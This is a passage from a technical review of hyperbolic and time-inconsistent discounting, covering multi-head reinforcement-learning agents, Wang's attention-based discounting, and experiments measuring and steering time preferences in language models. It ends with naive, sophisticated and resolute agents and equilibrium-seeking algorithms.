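When k = 1, w(γ) is 1 for every factor, so the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+t) is the plain average of γ^t over all factors between 0 and 1. Smaller values of k put more weight on factors close to 1.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of its rewards, so averaging its values under different discount factors gives its value under the averaged discount weights. Fedus and colleagues gave a neural network several output heads, each estimating values for a different γ. The heads share most of the network, and each learns from its own Bellman equation. The agent combines their estimates in a weighted sum that approximates the integral, then takes the action with the highest total. Learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1, so the largest γ has to stay below 1. At very long delays, the term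 with the largest γ dominates, and the discounting becomes nearly exponential.

The agent's combined preferences can reverse even though each head is consistent by itself. The table shows the opening example for an agent with only two heads, whose discount factors are 0.1 and 0.9.

| Calculation | Value of 16 on Monday | Value of 30 on Monday | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
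| Head with γ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 16 | 3 |
| Head with γ = 0.9 | 14.4 | 24.3 | 16 | 27 |
| Equal weights on both days | 8 | 12.3 | 16 | 15 |
| Equal weights on Monday, 0.1 and 0.9 on Tuesday | 8 | 12.3 | 16 | 24.6 |

If the agent weights the two heads equally on both days, it plans on Monday to wait but takes the 16 on Tuesday. To keep to Monday's plan, it would have to change the weights as time passes. On Monday, the first head multiplies any reward from Tuesday onward by at least one factor of 0.1, and the second head by at least one factor of 0.9. If the agent uses these factors as the heads' weights on Tuesday, it waits.

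Sozou's account of risk supports changing the weights. Suppose the daily chance that the rewards remain available is either 0.1 or 0.9, with each equally likely at first. If the rewards are still available on Tuesday, 0.9 has become nine times as likely as 0.1, which gives the weights in the last row. An agent that discounts hyperbolically because it is unsure of a constant risk should therefore become more patient the longer the rewards remain available. It will keep its plan unless it returns to its original beliefs each morning.

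Fedus and colleagues introduce their method with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow, then offers the same amounts in 365 or 366 days. Many people would take the smaller sum in the first case and the larger in the second. Uncertain risk explains this common-delay effect well, but it gives no reason to expect people to change their minds a year later, because they would have more reason to trust an offer that still stood.

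Whether an agent with several heads foresees its reversals depends on how the heads learn. If they all evaluate the policy the agent actually follows, their values on Monday already reflect that it will take the 16 on Tuesday. If each head instead assumes the agent will take the action that head rates best, the first assumes it will take the 16 and the second assumes it will wait. The average of their values on Monday is then 12.95, which is more than either plan is worth, so the agent expects more than it can get.

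### Tests in Pathworld and Atari

Fedus and colleagues first tested their method in a simple environment called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths, where path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. In each episode, the environment randomly draws the agent's risk of dying along the way, which the agent cannot observe. The researchers trained the agent without this risk but with hyperbolic discounting, then compared its value estimates with the true expected rewards.

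When k matched the real distribution of risk, at 0.05, the mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single exponential factor. A single factor does not fit both short and long paths. With γ = 0.975, the agent overvalues the 16-step path at 2.67, when its true value is 4/1.8, or 2.22, and undervalues the 100-step path at 0.80, when its true value is 10/6, or 1.67.

The hyperbolic agent's advantage depends on knowing the risk fairly well. With k = 0.1, twice the correct value, its error was 0.493, only a little better than that of the best exponential factor. With k = 0.025, half the correct value, its error was 0.814, worse than that of the best exponential factor. When the researchers drew the risk from a uniform distribution instead, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic values and 0.266 for γ = 0.975. In the original test, an agent using γ = 0.975 also picked the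 best path, so the hyperbolic agent's better estimates did not lead to a better choice.

Pathworld cannot show a preference reversal, because the agent makes only one decision. After choosing a path, the agent follows it to the end or dies. A test for reversals would have to let the agent reconsider partway, for example by placing a smaller reward beside a long path.

On Atari games, the hyperbolic agent did better than Rainbow, a strong exponential agent, on 14 of 19 games. The researchers then trained another agent that had the same heads but chose its actions using a single exponential factor. It did about as well, with no significant difference. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, which helps the network represent the game, rather than from acting on hyperbolic values. These results give little evidence about whether hyperbolic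 discounting is useful in Atari games, and they don't measure how often it produces reversals.

### Restarting the clock or letting it run

Later researchers disagreed about what a hyperbolic agent should do as time passes. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat the discount function S(t) as the chance of surviving from the start of the task until time t. An agent at time t weights a reward at a later time τ by S(τ)/S(t), the chance of surviving to τ given survival to t. The agent divides every remaining weight by the same S(t), so it has no reason to change its plan, although the best action in a given state depends on how much time has passed.

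They criticise Fedus and colleagues' agent because its policy ignores elapsed time and so can't represent preference reversals, by which they mean choosing the smaller reward early in a task and the larger one in an otherwise identical choice later. An agent that keeps measuring time from the start of the task can reverse its preference in this way and still follow every plan it makes. Fedus and colleagues' agent always makes the same choice in the same state, but may break its plans. The criticism is correct, but it concerns a different kind of reversal from the one that undermines commitments.

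Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, argue that an agent with non-exponential discounting will not follow the policies either method produces, because the policy that is best today will not look best tomorrow. This objection is fair if the agent weights rewards by their delay from the present, but it does not apply to Schultheis and colleagues' agent as they define it, which always measures time from a fixed start. Bayraktar and colleagues instead look for policies that the agent would have no reason to abandon at any later step. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) continues this work.

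In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) tested an agent that keeps the many exponential heads but changes the weight on each with elapsed time, in proportion to w_i · γ_i^t, as in the last row of the table. They compared it on 50 Atari games with a version that reset its weights at every step. It scored higher in 39 of them, and the median improvement was 18 per cent. It kept a considerable advantage when they gave the other agent the time as well.

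This is the best evidence that resetting the clock hurts performance in practice, though reversed plans may not explain the whole loss. A hyperbolic curve flattens with delay, so an agent whose clock keeps running becomes much more patient as the game goes on, while one that resets its clock stays as impatient as it was at the start. If a game rewards long-term planning, the extra patience could raise the first agent's score even if the second never reversed a plan.

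Moghimi and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn the weights on their output heads with a method like Xu and colleagues'. If such an agent measured delays from a fixed starting time, its preferences would still change whenever training changed the weights. If it measured delays from the current step, it could also reverse its plans between updates.

### Learning attention weights with two value functions

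None of these agents discounts in the way that Wang describes. Ordinary value learning adds up rewards and never divides by a total, so a step without a reward takes no weight from the others. In a deterministic task, however, an agent could learn Wang's values using standard methods. With default discount factors of δ^t, the value of a sequence is the ratio of two sums,

N = Σ_t δ^t · exp(u_t/λ) · u_t and Z = Σ_t δ^t · exp(u_t/λ),

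where u_t is the utility of the reward in period t. Both are ordinary exponentially discounted returns. N treats exp(u/λ) · u as the reward at each step, and Z treats exp(u/λ) as the reward. An agent could therefore learn each with a separate head, using the same factor δ, and value a plan at N/Z. This construction is not part of Wang's paper, but it follows directly from the formula.

For the earlier sequence with utilities of 10 and 20, δ = 0.9 and λ = 10, N is 160.2 and Z is 9.37. Their ratio is 17.1, the same as before.

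The ratio of the two heads can be inconsistent even though each head is consistent. In example A, N stays at 14.8 for the reward of utility 2 and 60.3 for the reward of utility 3 as the rewards approach. Z, the denominator of the attention weights, falls by 10 for both options over the last ten periods. This raises N/Z for the smaller reward above N/Z for the larger one, so the agent abandons its plan to wait.

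The ratio also has a step-by-step form. If V and Z′ are the value and the second sum from the next period onward, the value now is

(1 − g) · u + g · V, with g = δZ′ / (exp(u/λ) + δZ′).

This resembles a Bellman equation with a variable factor g, but unlike Pitis's factor Γ, Z′ depends on what the agent does later. Ten periods ahead in example A, the next empty period reduces the value of the smaller option by 5.7 per cent and the larger by 2.2 per cent. The smaller option therefore gains proportionally more as each period passes.

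The reversal happens because the agent recalculates v, the value of its best plan, as time passes. It could avoid the reversal by keeping the v it calculated at the start. With that v, N − vZ is zero for the best plan and at most zero for any other, so the best plan also maximises an ordinary discounted return in which each step's reward is exp(u/λ) · (u − v). An empty period therefore has a reward of −v. In example A, v is 1.31 ten periods ahead. If the agent still uses this value at the moment of choice, the smaller reward scores 5.1 and the larger 13.1, so it waits. If it recalculates the best ratio, v rises to 2.00, and the penalty for the 16 empty periods before the larger reward becomes large enough that it takes the smaller one.

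Both heads have to evaluate the same policy, or their ratio won't describe anything the agent could do. If each head used the actions that maximized its own total, the head for Z would use actions that prolong the episode, since every empty step adds to its total.

### How the episode sets the evaluation window

In most reinforcement-learning tasks, the designer defines when an episode ends. Extra steps without a reward after the last reward do not change an ordinary agent's values, but in the two-head agent each of these steps adds to Z and lowers the value of everything else. The rule for ending an episode therefore sets the end of the evaluation window, which Wang's formula does not specify.

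If the episode ends when the agent collects a reward, the smaller, sooner option has a shorter window than the larger, later one, and an agent with a patient default can abandon a plan to wait for the larger reward. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, both windows end at the same time, and an agent choosing between two single rewards can only switch from the sooner one to the later one. A designer could change which plans an agent keeps by changing when the episode ends, without altering the rewards or the discount factor.

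In a task that never ends, the window is infinite. With δ = 0.99, the empty steps after an immediate reward add 99 to Z. If λ = 1 and that reward has a utility of 2, it is then worth 0.14, compared with 2 if the episode ends when the agent collects it.

The window starts at the current period because value functions estimate what will happen from the current state onward, which leaves out elapsed periods. To keep those periods in the window, the agent would need to include in its state running totals of N and Z from the start of the episode. Moghimi and colleagues give their agent a running total of past rewards so that it can keep judging risk by the preferences it had at the start.

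### Why the ratio fails when outcomes are random

If an action can lead to several sequences, the two heads learn the averages of N and Z over all of them, so their ratio is E[N]/E[Z]. Wang's axioms apply expected utility to whole sequences, so an uncertain option should be worth the average value of its possible sequences. That average is E[N/Z], which is not the same as E[N]/E[Z].

The difference can be large. A gamble that ends the episode at once with a utility of 1 or 3, each equally likely, has an expected value of 2. With λ = 1, the average of N is 31.5 and the average of Z is 11.4, so the heads give it a value of 31.5/11.4, or 2.76. An agent using these heads would choose the gamble over a certain utility of 2.5.

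The ratio of averages weights each outcome by its Z as well as by its probability. The outcome of 3 has a Z about 7.4 times as large as the outcome of 1, so the agent acts as if it were 7.4 times as likely. Long waits also raise Z. If a reward of utility 2 is equally likely to come immediately or after ten empty periods, its expected value is 1.42, but the heads give 1.19. The error is the covariance between an outcome's value and its Z, divided by the average Z, so it is zero if every outcome has the same Z.

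Ranking options by the ratio can also put them in the wrong order. At the moment of choice in example A, the agent prefers a utility of 2 now to a utility of 3 after 16 periods. Suppose each option now has a 50 per cent chance of failing and leaving the agent with 100 empty periods instead. Under expected utility, the options are worth 1.00 and 0.83, and adding the same risk to both can't change their order. The values computed from the heads are 0.14 and 0.44, so the agent switches to the later reward. Its choices would fit a different theory, in which people divide their attention among possible outcomes as well as dates, but they would violate Wang's independence axiom.

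One remedy is to wait until each episode ends, calculate N/Z for the sequence that occurred, and train a single head to predict that ratio. For a fixed policy, this gives the correct expected value. But the agent could then no longer learn from its own estimate of the next state's value, so it would need complete episodes and usually more of them. Another remedy is to learn the joint distribution of N and Z instead of their averages. Moghimi and colleagues expect to need such joint distributions for objectives that combine returns over several timescales, and leave learning them to future work.

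## Whether language models discount through attention

Large language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. They gather information from earlier tokens through a mechanism also called attention. Its weights usually have the same mathematical form as Wang's and add up to 1. Wang notes the shared formula and hopes it will help connect the discounting model with other theories of attention. But a transformer spreads its weights over tokens instead of dates, and researchers have not shown that these weights determine how much a model values later rewards.

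### What an attention head computes

A transformer's attention is the work of many small units called heads. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set out the standard equations. A head turns the internal vector for each token i into a key k_i and a value v_i, and turns the vector at the current position into a query q. The product of the query and a key gives that token a score, e_i = q · k_i. The head then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function and uses them to mix the value vectors:

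α_i = exp(e_i/θ) / Σ_j exp(e_j/θ), and y = Σ_i α_i · v_i.

The temperature θ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, as λ does in Wang's model. In models that generate text, a head can attend only to tokens up to the current position, so it can attend to a future reward only through tokens already in the text.

An attention head could in principle calculate Wang's value for a sequence. Suppose θ is 1 and each period has exactly one token, whose score is u(s_t)/λ + log(d_t) and whose value vector holds the utility u(s_t). With δ = 0.9 and λ = 10, the scores for the earlier sequence with utilities of 10 and 20 are 1.0 and 1.9. The weights are then 0.29 and 0.71, and the output is 17.1, as in Wang's model.

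Nothing in training specifically pushes an attention head to work this way. Its attention scores are learned and may reflect grammar, position or topic instead of the size of a reward. Its value vectors contain many numbers, none of which has to represent utility. A model also has many heads in each of dozens of layers, with further processing in between, so a later layer can amplify information that one head gave little weight.

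In Wang's model, a reward 3,650 days away comes after 3,650 empty periods, each of which takes some attention. But in a prompt, "in 3650 days" is only a few tokens longer than "in 1 day", so there are hardly any extra tokens to compete for attention. If a language model still values the later payment much less, the likely reason is what the words mean.

Language models use softmax again at the end, to turn their final scores into next-token probabilities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) show that this step has the same form as the random utility model, a standard economic account of noisy choice. They used this model to estimate risk aversion in twelve language models, though the estimates changed with the wording of the task. Wang warns against confusing this kind of formula, which gives the probability of choosing an option, with the discounting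 formula, in which Wang's weights help set the option's value.

### Long inputs thin out attention

Transformers do share one consequence of a fixed total with Wang's model. If the scores stay within a fixed range, each token's weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows, as Veličković and colleagues proved. Suppose one relevant token scores g more than each of the others, which all score the same. With θ = 1, its weight is

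1 / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−g)).

This is Wang's formula for a single delayed reward with a patient default, with irrelevant tokens in place of empty periods. The weight falls hyperbolically as the text gets longer.

When Google's Gemma 2B model read about 4,000 tokens of computer code, the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in a head averaged 5.7. A token with that advantage over all the others would have an attention weight of 0.75 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.07 in one of 4,000. But the largest gap in any head was 14.8, which would keep over 99 per cent of the weight on one token among 4,000. How much attention spreads out in texts of ordinary length therefore varies greatly between heads.

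Later work treats this thinning as an engineering problem. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), a softmax head can keep its focus only if the gap in scores grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The paper's proposed replacement for softmax gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them takes no weight from the important ones. *DashAttention* (2026) also uses sparse attention to limit the spread. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find relevant documents in inputs of around a million tokens to thinning. One remedy it considers removes the fixed total by adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so the token weights add up to less than 1.

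These papers concern finding information, which is different from valuing it. A model that misses a future payment in a long document has not discounted it, because it would be just as likely to miss an immediate payment mentioned in the same place.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to testing whether long inputs affect values. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between two outcomes at a time, and used the choices to fit a utility to each outcome. They then repeated the questions after long passages of unrelated software code and bug reports. The utilities stayed highly correlated with the originals, and the ones they tracked as the passages grew longer changed very little. This is some evidence that extra text does not by itself change what a model prefers. However, both options came at the end of the prompt, so any thinning of attention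 would have affected them about equally. The added text also did not describe periods of waiting.

### Attention and time preference in a small model

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for the parts of a model that affect choices between sooner and later outcomes. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters. One of their methods was activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied the output of one component from the first run into the second, and measured how much the second run's choice changed.

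Four methods for locating the preference pointed to layers 17 to 35. In a patching experiment with 71 pairs of prompts, the attention component of layer 24 had the largest effect. While the model was reading the question, its internal vectors already distinguished time horizons ranging from seconds to centuries. Over the few tokens between the user's turn and the model's reply, attention helped turn this information into a preference for one option.

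This shows that attention carries information that affects the choice, but not that the model discounts by dividing attention among dates. Patching replaces the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so it does not reveal how any head divided its weight. To support an account like Wang's, researchers would have to find heads whose weight on a reward rises with its size and falls as the prompt lists more empty periods, then change those weights directly and see whether the model's valuation changed.

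Layer 24 may also matter less in other models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models. In the smallest, restoring the output of the best attention layer recovered about nine-tenths of the difference between the two runs. In those with 4 to 14 billion parameters, it recovered only 18 to 30 per cent, which suggests that larger models spread the computation across more components. The region is also not specialised for time, since the researchers could tell from many of the same layers, with about 95 per cent accuracy, whether a chain of reasoning contained earlier errors.

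They also steered the model by adding to its internal state a vector pointing from short-term answers towards long-term ones. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4 compared with the unsteered model. Somewhat stronger steering made the text worse.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) tested the same approach on a model eight times as large. The model was offered money now or a larger amount after one of twelve delays, from an hour to ten years. Averaged over the delays, the later amount had to be 2.7 times the immediate one for the unsteered model to choose it. Strong steering at layer 40 raised this ratio to 8.3 in one direction and lowered it to 1.1 in the other. A random vector of the same size had a smaller and less consistent effect.

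This kind of steering leaves the attention formula unchanged, so it is not evidence about how the model divides its attention. It also may not isolate time because, as Mráz and Shenk acknowledge, long-term answers in the training examples tended to be more abstract and preventive, while short-term ones were more urgent and practical.

### Discount rates that depend on the question

Estimates of how steeply language models discount vary widely. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 compared the dates first and considered the amounts only when the dates were the same. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to choices over delays of up to 50 years and found that every model they tested discounted more steeply than people do.

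Rios-Sialer and colleagues seemed to find that language models discount the future less steeply than people do. They gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller amount today and a larger one later. The answers implied a hyperbolic discount rate k of 0.0025 per day for the 4B Qwen model and 0.0016 for an 8B version, compared with 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in 100 days is worth $80 today to the 4B model and $43 to a person.

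The model no longer appeared patient when the method changed. For each question, the new method raised or lowered the later amount, to at most 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's answer switched. The table gives the results, including some for prompts that asked the model to reason step by step or to answer as a heroin user.

| Model and prompt | k from the questionnaire | Questions with a switching point | Median k at those points |
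|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct answer | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| 4B, step-by-step reasoning | – | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| 8B, direct answer | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| 8B, step-by-step reasoning | – | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |
| 8B, step-by-step reasoning as a heroin user | – | 13 of 27 | 0.012 |

By this measure, the 4B model's median discount rate was seven times its questionnaire rate and higher than the human median rate. The medians also leave out questions on which the model never switched, so they are a poor summary of its preferences.

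The 4B model became more impatient when it reasoned step by step. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and once cited inflation risk as a reason not to wait. The researchers call this present bias, but every question offered an immediate payment, so the test cannot separate a special preference for the present from general impatience.

The 8B model's surprising patience came specifically from the condition in which it reasoned step by step as a heroin user. It chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 original questions, often explaining that waiting would help its recovery. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately. Real heroin users in the study that supplied the human figures discounted about twice as steeply as other people, so the model was probably drawing on what people write about recovery.

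The stated reasoning did not always match the answer. The 4B model once explained why it preferred $14 today and then chose the later payment. In another case, it switched its choice when the later payment rose from $924 to $925, but both times it gave nearly the same argument for taking the money today. A discount rate fitted to such answers may not describe any stable preference.

Mazeika and colleagues found more regular behaviour in GPT-4o. They had the model choose between $1,000 now and various amounts one to 60 months later, then traced its discount curve from the amounts at which it was indifferent. A hyperbola fitted the curve closely, but an exponential did not. Across several models, the hyperbolic fit was better for more capable models, though the analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

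The shape of larger models' discount curves doesn't by itself support the researchers' conclusion that these models place considerable weight on the future. That weight also depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.016, while an exponential with a monthly factor of 0.99 gives it 0.55.

Hyperbolic discounting in a language model could have causes other than attention. Wang's model produces a hyperbola when the default is patient, but so do uncertainty about a constant risk and noisy estimates of future rewards. A language model might also reproduce the pattern from human writing. Wang's model makes a more specific prediction, that the discount parameter k falls as the reward grows. Mráz and Shenk varied the immediate payment from $30 to $800 while keeping the ratios between the payments fixed. This design could help test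 the prediction, but they pooled the amounts when they estimated the model's patience.

Other tests suggest that many models have no consistent discount curve to explain. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra money offered for waiting. A consistent discounter should wait more often when the delay is shorter or the extra money is greater. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

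In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions could change a model's patience. They gave twelve models a list of choices between about 20 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks, and asked where each would first switch to the later payment. They then told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to the largest possible change. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. Some models answered the same question consistently, while others gave scattered answers.

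The two models that followed the instructions also chose patiently when told to act as an AI assistant. Mazyaki and colleagues take this to mean that the models see themselves as future-oriented, but they may simply have associated the role with prudent advice. The list could not measure present bias because both payments lay in the future.

A more complicated task gave less stable results. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) described a worker who receives a job offer each day and can accept it permanently or stay on unemployment benefit and wait for a better one. The lowest wage a model accepts implies a discount factor. For most of the open models they tested, this factor averaged between 0.2 and 0.8 per day. Even at 0.8, income a week away would count for only about a fifth as much as income today.

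These numbers probably reflect mistakes in solving the problem as well as preferences. The basic prompt told the model to maximise its lifetime income, so the only reason to discount was the stated chance of dying each day. Many models recognised the task as a well-known problem in economics. Compared with an equivalent task about selling a financial asset, the job search raised the estimated factor by 0.46 for one model and lowered it by 0.52 for another.

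### Choosing something that will arrive too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and said when the outcome would be judged. If the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time.

The 4B model chose the payment that would arrive after the deadline in 47 to 53 per cent of cases. It was mostly picking whichever option was listed first. At these deadlines, swapping the order changed its choice in at least 94 per cent of cases. Without a deadline, the model seemed to have a firm preference, choosing the ten-year payment 96 per cent of the time, almost regardless of order.

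Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute the Claude results to a simple rule of choosing the smaller payment whenever the deadline is under ten years. But the larger payment arrives in exactly ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same pattern. When the deadline was 20 or 50 years away, the larger payment would have arrived in time, but two of the smaller Claude models followed the order of the options, which is better evidence of a shortcut. Changing the later delivery date to seven years would distinguish the ten-year rule from correct reasoning.

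This test shows whether a model can tell which outcomes are possible by a given date. It does not measure discounting, because even a very patient agent has no reason to choose money that will arrive too late to count.

### Questions without elapsed time

In all these experiments, the model answers questions about hypothetical delays at a single moment. Its answers can reveal a discount curve and, in some designs, a common-delay effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), for example, includes a test that offers a small reward now or a larger one later, then adds the same long delay to both. A model that switches to the larger reward in the second version violates stationarity, but it has not changed a plan.

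This kind of test can support a stronger prediction for a language model than for a person. If nobody retrains the model and each prompt contains only the rewards and their delays, the model will answer the same question the same way next month, apart from random variation. Its preferences are therefore time-invariant, and by Halevy's result a violation of stationarity implies time inconsistency. If someone started a fresh conversation when the smaller reward was due, the model would tend to take it.

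The prediction is weaker for a model working on a long task. Its earlier messages, including any plan it wrote, usually remain in its input, so a question asked later in the task differs from the same question asked without that history. It would take an experiment to find out whether the model then follows the plan or reconsiders it.

None of these researchers let time pass within a task. Cook and colleagues described a job search lasting many days but presented each wage offer in a separate prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work. None of the discounting experiments varied the number of empty periods independently of the delay.

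In Wang's theory, the reversal in example A happened because elapsed periods dropped out of the evaluation window. If a language model did divide its attention among periods, a full transcript could keep the elapsed ones in its evaluation window and help it stick to its plan. Software that deletes or summarises old messages to save space could then remove those periods and cause a reversal.

Researchers could test the effect of empty periods by describing the same payment in three ways. One prompt would offer "$120 in 30 days", another would add a calendar showing $0 on each day before the payment, and a third would add the same amount of unrelated text. If the calendar reduced the payment's value more than the unrelated text did, that would suggest empty periods compete with rewards. If both reduced it equally, input length would be the more likely cause.

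Researchers could test whether a model changes its plans by asking it to choose in advance between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. The model would then work through the intervening days of a simulated task and choose again when the smaller reward became available. Comparing runs with the full transcript, a summary, and no history would show whether any reversal came from the passage of time or from what remained in the model's input.

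## Keeping commitments when preferences will change

An agent whose preferences will reverse can fail to foresee the reversal, plan around it, or stick to its original plan anyway. Two agents with the same discount function can therefore behave differently in the same task.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent for any discount function d(t). At every step, a naive agent finds the plan that is best when it counts delays from the present, and takes that plan's first action without checking whether it will carry out the rest. A sophisticated agent also counts delays from the present, but it takes only actions that are best given what it will actually do later. A resolute agent counts delays from the start of the task, so after n steps it gives a reward t steps away a weight of d(t + n). It follows the plan that is best by those weights.

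In the gym example, the rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for the benefit one step later. The discount weights for these steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Once at the gym, the resolute agent still uses 1/2 and 1/3, so it values exercising at −8 + 10 = 2 and exercises. The other two agents now use 1 and 1/2, so they value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1.

| Agent | What it does | Value by the starting weights |
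|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home without buying | 0 |
| Naive | Buys the membership and goes home | −1 |

The sophisticated agent avoids the worst outcome but misses the best one. At the start, it would pay up to 1 extra for a membership that forced it to exercise. The naive agent would pay nothing extra, because it expects to exercise anyway.

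With exponential discounting, all three agents make the same choices. With other discount functions, it can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior which kind it is. An agent that goes home instead of exercising may be sophisticated, or it may dislike exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observation of an agent that discounts non-exponentially can leave its rewards too uncertain to predict what an exponential discounter with the same rewards would do. Offering the agent a membership that forces it to exercise would help, since only an agent that wanted to exercise and doubted that it would has a reason to pay extra for such a membership.

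### A game between successive selves

Lattimore and Hutter treat a sophisticated agent as a series of players, one for each time step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step and judges outcomes by its weights at that step. If the task has a last step, the game can be solved by backward induction. The agent works out what the last player will do, then what the player before it will do given that, and so on back to the present.

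In one example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at the first step and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 and choose again at the second step. At the first step, the agent weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights rewards at the last two steps by 3 and 1.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
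| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self values the last plan most, at 9, but its successor would abandon that plan, leaving the first self with 5. The first self therefore chooses the option that guarantees 8. A naive agent would choose the last plan, expecting 9, and get 5.

The sophisticated choice is still worse for both selves than the plan they could not keep. The first self gets 8 instead of 9, and the second gets 0 instead of 6. Both would benefit from a device that held the second self to the plan.

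Backward induction produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy where no self can do better, judged by its own discount weights, by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter proved that one exists even when the task never ends. They assume finitely many actions and observations, bounded rewards, and that the discounted value of the remaining rewards shrinks to zero in the long run. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so for them the last condition rules out environments that keep giving high rewards forever. To prove the result, they cut the task off after a fixed number of steps, find an equilibrium by backward induction, and then move the cut-off ever later. Some sequence of these equilibria converges to a single policy, which is an equilibrium of the endless task.

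There may be more than one equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter return to their agent that endlessly postpones a growing reward because it counts only the current step and the next. Its two equilibria are to collect at every odd step or at every even step. Each self waits for the larger reward if it expects its successor to collect, and otherwise collects immediately. The odd-step policy yields 1/2 at the first step, and the even-step policy yields 2/3 at the second.

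Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self would pick the even-step policy, because it moves first and that policy gives it more. But at the second step, the second self has the first move, and by the same argument it would switch to the odd-step policy to get 3/4 at the third step. If every self can reconsider, the agent again postpones forever. Sophistication helps the agent only if later selves accept the equilibrium that an earlier one chose, which is already a kind of commitment.

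Mixing the two policies doesn't help either. If each self collected with probability one half, the first self would expect only 1/3 from waiting and would prefer a guaranteed 1/2. Skalse and Abate prove that an even mixture of two sophisticated policies need not be sophisticated. Lattimore and Hutter see the problem of choosing an equilibrium as another reason to give agents time-consistent discounting.

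### Algorithms that look for an equilibrium

An endless task has no last step to work back from. A learning algorithm can instead guess a policy, find the best action for the present self if later selves follow that policy, and repeat the process with the resulting policy. This procedure, called policy iteration, never makes the policy worse for an exponential discounter, but with a time-inconsistent agent it can keep returning to the same policies without settling on one.

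Suppose a chore gives a reward of −1 on the day the agent does it and 4 the next day, and the agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Doing the chore today is worth −1 + 0.45 × 4 = 0.8. If tomorrow's self will do it, waiting is worth −0.45 + 0.405 × 4 = 1.17. If no later self will ever do it, waiting is worth 0. So the agent waits if it expects its later selves to do the chore, and does it now if it expects them to wait. Policy iteration therefore alternates between doing the chore and waiting. There is an equilibrium in which each self does the chore with probability about 0.18, which makes doing it now and waiting equally good.

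*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* allows randomised policies for this reason, and adds a small bonus for randomness so that the policy changes smoothly as the values change. If the agent discounts the future strongly enough, policy iteration then converges exponentially fast to the only equilibrium of the modified problem. A smaller bonus brings the result closer to an equilibrium of the original problem but makes convergence harder to guarantee. With weak discounting, the method can fail even when there is only one equilibrium, as in a two-state counterexample where it ends up alternating between two policies. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) proves exponential convergence for a class of continuous-time problems. But *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes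 progress on learning equilibria by continuous-time reinforcement learning as very limited.

*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) proposes a method for tasks with a fixed end. It works backwards from the last step, choosing each self's action given what the later selves will do. One self's value can't be calculated from the next self's value alone, because the two weigh the same rewards differently. The algorithm therefore also tracks how each earlier self would value what comes later. Lesmana and Pun prove that it reaches an equilibrium. They tested it on an investment problem in which the inconsistency comes from a penalty on variance, so the test provides little evidence about how well it would work for hyperbolic discounting.

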